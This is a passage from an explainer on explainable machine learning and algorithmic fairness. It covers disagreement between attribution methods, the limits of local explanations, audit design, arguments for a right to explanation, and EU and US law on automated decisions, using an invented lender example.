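Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

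Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods explain a refusal by a lender that uses ten inputs, and these are their top three:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | District, −13 | Debt, −9 |
| 2 | Debt, −6 | District, −8 |
| 3 | Income, +3 | Income, −1 |

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top inputs that both methods list | 3/3 |
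| Rank agreement | Share listed in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share listed with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share listed in the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order for chosen inputs, here these three | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen inputs in the same order | 2/3 |

A report that gave only the first measure would call this perfect agreement, although the methods disagree about whether income helped the applicant.

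The researchers then compared six methods on real data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement on the top five inputs was higher, but the data had only seven inputs, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large regions very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

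Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Gradients show the effect of a small change in an input, while integrated gradients compares the applicant with a baseline, here the average applicant. For an applicant who earns 100,000 in an unflagged district, the gradients of the invented lender's formula are 10 for income and −20 for district. Integrated gradients gives +52.5 for income and +7 for district. Both results are correct, although they rank the inputs differently and give district opposite signs.

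People who use these methods rarely have a principled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. They report that in 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found high levels of disagreement among counterfactual methods too, depending mainly on the dataset and the type of search. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make reports more consistent, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

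A sensible rule for reporting would be:

1. State the question before running any method, such as "How much does the flag lower this applicant's score compared with the average applicant?"
2. Choose the methods that answer it, and fix their settings and reference population in advance.
3. Report the result of every method, including those that conflict, with at least one measure that takes account of signs.
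4. Where methods that answer the same question disagree, change the input, rerun the model and report what happens.
5. If that test is impossible, report the point as unresolved.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. Suppose two models each predict repayment correctly for 90 of 100 past borrowers, but one relies on district and the other on years in the current job. Faithful explanations will include district for the first model but not the second. Neither explanation can establish that district is needed to predict repayment.

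An auditor should therefore explain the exact version of the model that the lender uses, and repeat the work whenever the lender retrains it. The second model is also evidence, because a lender that could predict equally well without the flag cannot defend the flag on grounds of accuracy.

### What explanations of single decisions can settle

An auditor may be able to learn something about other applicants from one applicant's attribution of −13 for the district flag, but this depends on what else the auditor knows about the model, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

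They start with F, the set of all models that the auditor considers possible. Learning the decision on one applicant narrows this to F_predict, the models that make the same prediction. Learning the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

P( F_explain on S is smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

where S is a random sample of other cases and "on S" means the patterns of predictions that the models can produce there. In other words, an informative explanation has some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions that was still possible before.

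If the auditor knows that the lender's score is a linear formula, the gradients of 10 and −20 and a single score reveal the entire formula. But suppose the lender may have added a tiny ripple:

Score = 10 × income − 20 × district flag + 0.01 × sin(10,000 × income)

The ripple never changes a score by more than 0.01 points, but it makes the gradient for income swing between −90 and 110. If an auditor cannot rule out such ripples, one gradient gives them no information about how the model scores other people.

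Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the auditor knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient changes only slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Some counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
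| The nearest counterfactual | – | No limit on complexity is needed for trees or smooth functions |

The nearest counterfactual is more useful because every case closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. Most software searches for a close counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. If one explanation from a method is uninformative for a set of models, any finite number of explanations from that method is also uninformative.

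These theorems concern what an auditor can conclude with certainty. They allow for extremely irregular models that ordinary training may rarely produce, and they cover only tabular data. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding errors in code, and they leave probabilistic conclusions to future work. Their standard for an informative explanation is low, because the explanation only has to restrict the model in a tiny region around the applicant. The practical lesson for an auditor is to obtain a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation.

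Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that if auditors can only submit cases and read the outputs, no explanation method can certify that a model treats groups alike. Two models can behave identically on every case an auditor tries and differ on others, so their explanations may match even if only one model is fair. Researchers have also shown that the owner of a biased model can make its explanations look harmless.

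The conclusion is right if certifying means proving, but the same limit applies to any test on a finite number of cases. Auditors can still estimate how common the problem could be. Suppose they draw 300 applicants at random from those the lender decides on, change each one's recorded group, and rerun the model the lender uses. If no decision changes, they can be 95% confident that the change would affect fewer than 1% of applicants. This works only if the auditors choose the cases and know which model they are testing. It also doesn't detect bias through proxies, which needs separate tests.

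### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | The owner can no longer choose the most flattering explanation | They may still lack the access to check it |
| Fixed settings | Nobody can try several settings and report the most convenient result | The chosen method may suit a different question |
| Access to the model and data | Auditors can confirm which model is in use, rerun it and retrain it | A large model may remain too complicated to follow |
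| Direct outcome tests | The result does not depend on an explanation's fidelity | They cover only the groups and changes that somebody thinks to test |
| Models readable by design | No separate explanation can misrepresent the model | The model may be less accurate, and may still be biased |

These remedies work best together. Fixing the settings matters because LIME's fidelity depends on choices such as the number of altered copies and the width of the neighbourhood, as Mhasawade and colleagues note. But this does not help if the owner fixes the settings privately after seeing the results, so an independent auditor should set or record them in advance.

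Direct tests should come first because they are the hardest to misread. The audit Popoola and Sheppard recommend begins with ordinary measures of fairness in outcomes. It then compares explanations between groups, tests pairs of cases that differ in the protected attribute, and measures how much people would have to change to get a favourable decision. For high-stakes decisions, they also recommend repeating the audit on later data and studying whether people from the affected groups can identify the main reason for a decision and know how to contest it.

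Readable models remove the fidelity problem. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the COMPAS reanalysis, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use such models because explanations added afterwards can be misleading and are often wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues repeat her point that an imitation with less than perfect fidelity must be wrong about some people. They also found that those people may be concentrated in one group.

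The usual objection to using readable models instead of complex ones is that they are less accurate. Krishna et al. and Dai et al. both justify explaining complex models by noting that deep neural networks often predict better than simpler models. But on pneumonia records, the readable model built by Caruana et al. did slightly better than a random forest. Any loss of accuracy probably depends on the data, and a short readable formula is much more realistic for loan files than for X-rays, where the inputs are unnamed pixels.

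A lender can train a readable model and a complex one on the same records and compare their errors on new applicants, separately for each group. It doesn't have to settle the general dispute to do this. If the readable model does as well, the lender has no reason to choose the complex one for accuracy. If it does worse, the lender at least knows how many more mistakes the readable model would make and who would be affected.

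Anyone who sees the hypothetical lender's formula can find the flag and ask the lender to justify it, although a readable model can still be unfair.

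## The fairness case for explanations in high-stakes decisions

Applicants can ask the invented lender to justify its district flag only if they know the flag exists. There are four main arguments that institutions owe people explanations in credit, hiring, welfare, medicine and criminal justice. Explanations can help people check that everyone faces the same standard, correct mistakes, contest a decision or plan for the next one, and scrutinise institutions with power over them. Each argument faces objections, some of which are easier to answer than others.

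### The same standard for everyone

A lender should apply the same standard to two applicants who are alike in every way that matters for a loan, and explanations let the applicants compare the standards it used. One objection is that an auditor can test outcomes instead. Deck and colleagues accept part of this objection, pointing out that comparing approval or error rates requires no explanation method, and they cite researchers who think fairness audits don't need explanations.

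But a refused applicant cannot learn from an outcome test what standard the institution applied or why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs that used personality tests in 2012 and 2013. Every employer turned him down, and he learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family. Someone who learns only that they were refused a job because of their credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the evidence for doing so is weak.

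This reply supports a duty to state and defend the standard, which is different from a duty to provide feature attributions. An attribution can show that a credit score lowered an applicant's rating, but only the employer can explain why it thinks credit scores matter. A plain statement of the standard can also expose a problem that technical checks miss. Doctors could have questioned the health algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs if they had been told that it ranked patients by how much their care would cost. Outcome tests are still the better way to find out whether groups fare differently.

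### Correcting errors

Rudin and colleagues argue that transparency is itself a form of procedural fairness, because people cannot correct errors in a calculation they cannot see. They count 137 variables behind COMPAS. At a 1% error rate, about 75% of forms would have at least one error and 40% would have two or more, so their warning that almost every form could have several is overstated. If the risk score uses only six inputs, as the developer maintains, errors would affect about 6% of scores, which is still a lot of people when the score influences decisions about jail.

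Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and only afterwards noticed the error on his form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that defendants need to see the calculation as well as the data.

Even when people can see the calculation, they may not find the error. Rudin and colleagues also describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander. People have little reason to report errors in their own favour, so institutions need to check their records as well.

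Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and remove their reason to invest in better models. Rudin and colleagues reply that several studies have found that readable models predict reoffending as accurately as secret ones. Some readable models are short enough for a judge to memorise, and academics are willing to develop them at no cost to the courts. This reply is strong for criminal justice, but it does not apply where a secret model is more accurate. In those cases, a company can disclose the model confidentially to a court or regulator, although the person affected then has to trust someone else's check.

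### Contesting a decision and planning ahead

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh uses this case to argue for a right to explanation based on "informed self-advocacy", which includes the ability to influence the rules, hold decision-makers to account, and plan with the rules in mind.

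She argues that people have a weighty interest in self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution that has power over them, and that explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives, with a tolerable burden. The right to an explanation covers both public institutions and private ones that control important opportunities.

She distinguishes two kinds of explanation that people need. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people contest a decision or argue for a different rule. A causal explanation describes what people generally have to do to achieve a result, such as repaying a loan, which helps them plan. It describes causes in the world, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes the model's behaviour.

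A simple explanation of a rule can expose a serious mistake, even to people who haven't seen the code. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the system would assume an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 when the person had no work and properly claimed benefits.

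Disclosure may also help people game the rule. If the invented lender's applicants learned about the flag, some might give a relative's address in another district. Vredenburgh replies that causal explanations encourage people to change what really affects the outcome instead of a proxy for it. This is only a partial answer, because she also wants institutions to disclose the rule, which may contain proxies. The objection is strongest in fraud detection, where offenders deliberately adapt. It is weak for inputs that people cannot change, such as age or past convictions.

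A simple explanation may omit what matters, a detailed one may be useful only to experts, and writing a personal one for everybody would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, with experts who help people use it for free. For complex models, she suggests using a simpler model that imitates the original. But the institution would have to check how closely the simpler model matches the original for each group before presenting it as the rule.

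*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. MINT Research (2025), a group with which both authors are affiliated, reports their view that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether something else, such as an audit or an easy appeal, would protect people equally well. An appeal would do little for someone who doesn't know what to dispute, but a person whose application gets a full new review may not need an explanation of the first decision.

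### Public scrutiny

Explanations also matter to people who are not the subject of a decision. According to MINT Research, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge how governing power is used, and that opaque computer systems may prevent them from doing so. Rudin and colleagues similarly argue that few people can debate a secret risk-score formula with an unknown number of inputs, whereas anyone can debate whether a court should treat young defendants as higher risks.

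However, explanations may reassure the public without making decisions any fairer. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even though the scenario suggested the model was unfair. In another study, people's judgements of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome favoured them. A third found that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. The bar exam experiment described earlier found that irrelevant detail could increase trust in a discriminatory model.

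Deck and colleagues reply that explanations should lead people to see a system as fair only if it is. A lender therefore cannot cite satisfied applicants as evidence of fairness. It could instead plant errors in sample decisions and measure how many of the errors applicants notice with each type of explanation.

### Opaque human decisions

Some people object that it is unfair to demand more of algorithms than of judges or managers, who often cannot fully explain their own decisions. Rudin and colleagues agree that judges are inconsistent and opaque, and say that dropping COMPAS without a transparent replacement would leave the courts with another black box. Vredenburgh's right to explanation also applies to human bureaucracies. It requires an organisation to give its rules and the reasons for them, which it can do without knowing everything in an official's mind. UK guidance already calls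 for employers to set clear rules of conduct and record the reasons for disciplinary action.

An algorithm's decision can also be easier to explain than a judge's in one respect, because an auditor can change one input and run the model again but cannot ask a judge to decide the same case again with no memory of it.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues examined what researchers claim explanations can do for fairness. They searched two databases in September 2022, selected 122 articles, and followed citations to reach a total of 175. They grouped the articles' statements into seven claims:

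| Claim about what explanations do | Main problems |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness in general | It does not specify a kind of fairness. A model can meet a fairness measure without explanations, and people may consider a transparent model unfair |
| Help people report on formal measures of fairness | Many studies look only at the use of protected attributes, and a model's owner can manipulate the explanation |
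| Help people find the sources of unfairness | The result depends on assumptions, often unstated, about who counts as similar and which differences are fair |
| Help people reduce unfairness | Removing patterns specific to a group can harm that group. Hate speech, for example, differs according to its target |
| Inform people's judgement of fairness | Explanations can mislead, and there is little tested guidance on what affected people need |
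| Make people see a system as fairer | This is a poor goal in itself, because a misleading explanation can achieve it |
| Help people apply their own ideas of fairness | There is little evidence that explanations help people decide when to overrule a model |

The first claim is the vaguest. People often make the sixth without arguing that favourable perceptions are desirable. The second, fourth and seventh often overstate what existing methods can do. The third has better support, since several experiments described earlier traced a gap to particular inputs or records, but those experiments needed retraining or other direct tests to confirm what the explanations suggested.

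The survey assesses arguments and does not measure how often explanation methods succeed. Its search also predates most research on bias in large language models. Its most useful advice is to ask of any claim that explanations improve fairness: which method, which kind of fairness, how the method would help, and who would benefit. "Shapley values make lending fairer" names only the method, while "Splitting the score gap with Shapley values shows an auditor how many points come from district" is specific enough to check.

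### What different people need

| Person | Main question | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Is this decision right, and what can I do about it? | The data used, the rule and its reasons, realistic ways to get a better result, and how to appeal |
| Decision-maker | How much should I rely on this score? | What the score predicts, what it leaves out, and its error rates for similar people |
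| Auditor | Does the model disadvantage a group, and why? | The exact model, its training data, the outcomes, people's groups, and permission to rerun it |
| Court | Did the institution break the law? | Evidence that the other side can test, records of who chose the rule and why, and possible alternatives |

An explanation written for one of these people may be of little use to another. COMPAS risk scores, for instance, do not account for the current charge. Rudin and colleagues found that a man charged with kidnapping, who had no earlier offences, received the lowest possible score, and they worry that judges may not realise the charge is left out. A list of the inputs that most affected the man's score would not have warned the judge of this omission, but a defendant may care more about whether the recorded inputs are correct.

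### Explanation rights under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

The EU's highest court clarified this right on February 27, 2025, in a case against the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had relied on the company's automated assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. She actually had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The press release Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) gives the main points of the ruling:

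- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.
- If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

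National law cannot make a blanket exception to the right for trade secrets. The ruling entitles people to more than a list of inputs, and the second point describes something close to a counterfactual explanation. However, the ruling does not require a company to tell a refused customer how its decisions affect different groups.

### Explanation rights under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, affected people have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer,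 the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide the interpretation of Article 86. It wants explanations to give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. That would make the right more useful, but it is not settled law. The GDPR and Article 86 share only the word "meaningful", although BEUC says they use the same wording. The GDPR refers to the logic involved, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

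In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and delayed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review notes that Annex III systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. Article 86 does not mention these products, so patients may have to rely on the GDPR and medical law for an explanation.

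The amendment did not postpone Article 86. The Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, and the exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113* do not include the chapter that contains Article 86. But the provisions that define high-risk systems are postponed until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Older systems may also be exempt. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Read literally, this would allow a private lender to keep using an unchanged model without ever coming under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

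### Bias audits under EU law

The AI Act also requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to look for bias and correct it. A draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, is intended to help them do so, but it is not binding. The European Union gave delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Investigators often need data on race, health or religion to measure gaps between groups, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a in the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Providers must control access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other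 AI systems.

Article 4a also forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, which could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis. Public bodies that enforce equality law can seek evidence another way, by requesting documents about a system through the authority that supervises it. That authority can obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary.

### US credit law

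In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants specific principal reasons. Lenders cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. They generally list no more than four reasons. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

The notice may help an applicant find an error, but it is less useful for challenging indirect discrimination now that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. Unless the pending lawsuit reverses that change, an applicant who can show only that a neutral rule harms one group more has no claim under the regulation. A lender that deliberately used district to exclude Group 2 would still be treating people differently because of their group. In employment law, an agency cannot remove disparate impact by changing a regulation, because Congress wrote it into the statute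 in 1991.

### One refused loan

The invented lender's applicant from Group 2 earns 50,000 in a flagged district and scores 30. A US notice might give the principal reason as "the repayment record of your district," which is specific and true. Compared with the average applicant, district lowered the score by 13 points while income raised it by 2.5, so naming income as the principal reason would be misleading.

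An explanation that follows the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could say more:

"We used your income and your district. Your income added 50 points and your district took away 20. You needed 40 points. You would have received the loan if you had earned 10,000 more or lived in a district without this deduction."

The applicant can now check the address on file, challenge the deduction or plan to apply again. But neither letter includes any information about groups, and an applicant from Group 1 with the same income and district would receive identical letters.

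In the earlier example, ten people in each group would have repaid a loan. The flag caused the lender to refuse one of them in Group 1 and five in Group 2. The lender would give all six the same reason. To see the disparity, someone would need to know about all six refusals, each person's group, and how many people in each group would have repaid.

Regulators could make these letters more useful by requiring lenders to record the reasons in a standard form and count them by group. An auditor would then know where to look first.

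### What an audit report should contain

An audit report should give enough detail for another investigator to repeat the work and for a court to see where facts end and judgements begin. For the invented lender, it might include:

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| The question, the measure of fairness and the intended readers | Do people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups? Written for the regulator |
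| Who did the audit, who paid and what access they had | An outside firm, paid by the lender, with the full formula and all applications |
| The exact model, its use and the dates covered | Weights of 10 and −20, a cut-off of 40, and any cases in which staff overruled the result |
| The label and its relation to the real goal | Default within two years, used as a measure of ability to repay |
| The people studied and those missing | All applicants, but no repayment records for most of those refused |
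| Group gaps, numbers of people and margins of error | True positive rates of 80% and 40%, based on ten people in each group |
| Explanation methods, settings and fidelity in each group | Shapley values with correlations broken and all applicants as the reference, checked against the formula |
| Main findings and direct tests of them | District accounts for 10 of the 15 points between mean scores. Without the flag, both true positive rates would be 90% |
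| The origin of the problem | A manager's choice of weight, or a weight learned from incomplete records |
| The lender's justification and the alternatives | Expected defaults and wrongful refusals with and without the flag, separately for each group |
| Conflicting results and unanswered questions | Whether the refused applicants from flagged districts would have repaid |
| Remedies, deadlines and the person responsible | New decisions for people the flag caused the lender to refuse, and a date for the next audit |

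A large gap between small groups can be weak evidence. With ten people in each group, a difference at least as large as 80% against 40% would arise by chance about 17% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The auditor should report this uncertainty and examine more cases before estimating the size of the gap. The direct test without the flag is more certain because anyone can recalculate the same 20 decisions.

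The section on alternatives should help readers judge the lender's defence. If removing the flag would increase defaults, the report should compare that increase with the number of good borrowers the flag excludes. Whether the trade-off is acceptable is a moral and legal judgement, and the report should identify who made it and on what grounds.

Trade secrets and personal data can go in a confidential annex for the regulator or court. The public version should still give the rule in general terms, the gaps between groups, the limits of the evidence and the remedy. The lender should also write directly to the people whose cases it will reconsider. It can identify them from its own records, because every refused applicant from a flagged district who scored at least 20 would have received a loan without the flag.
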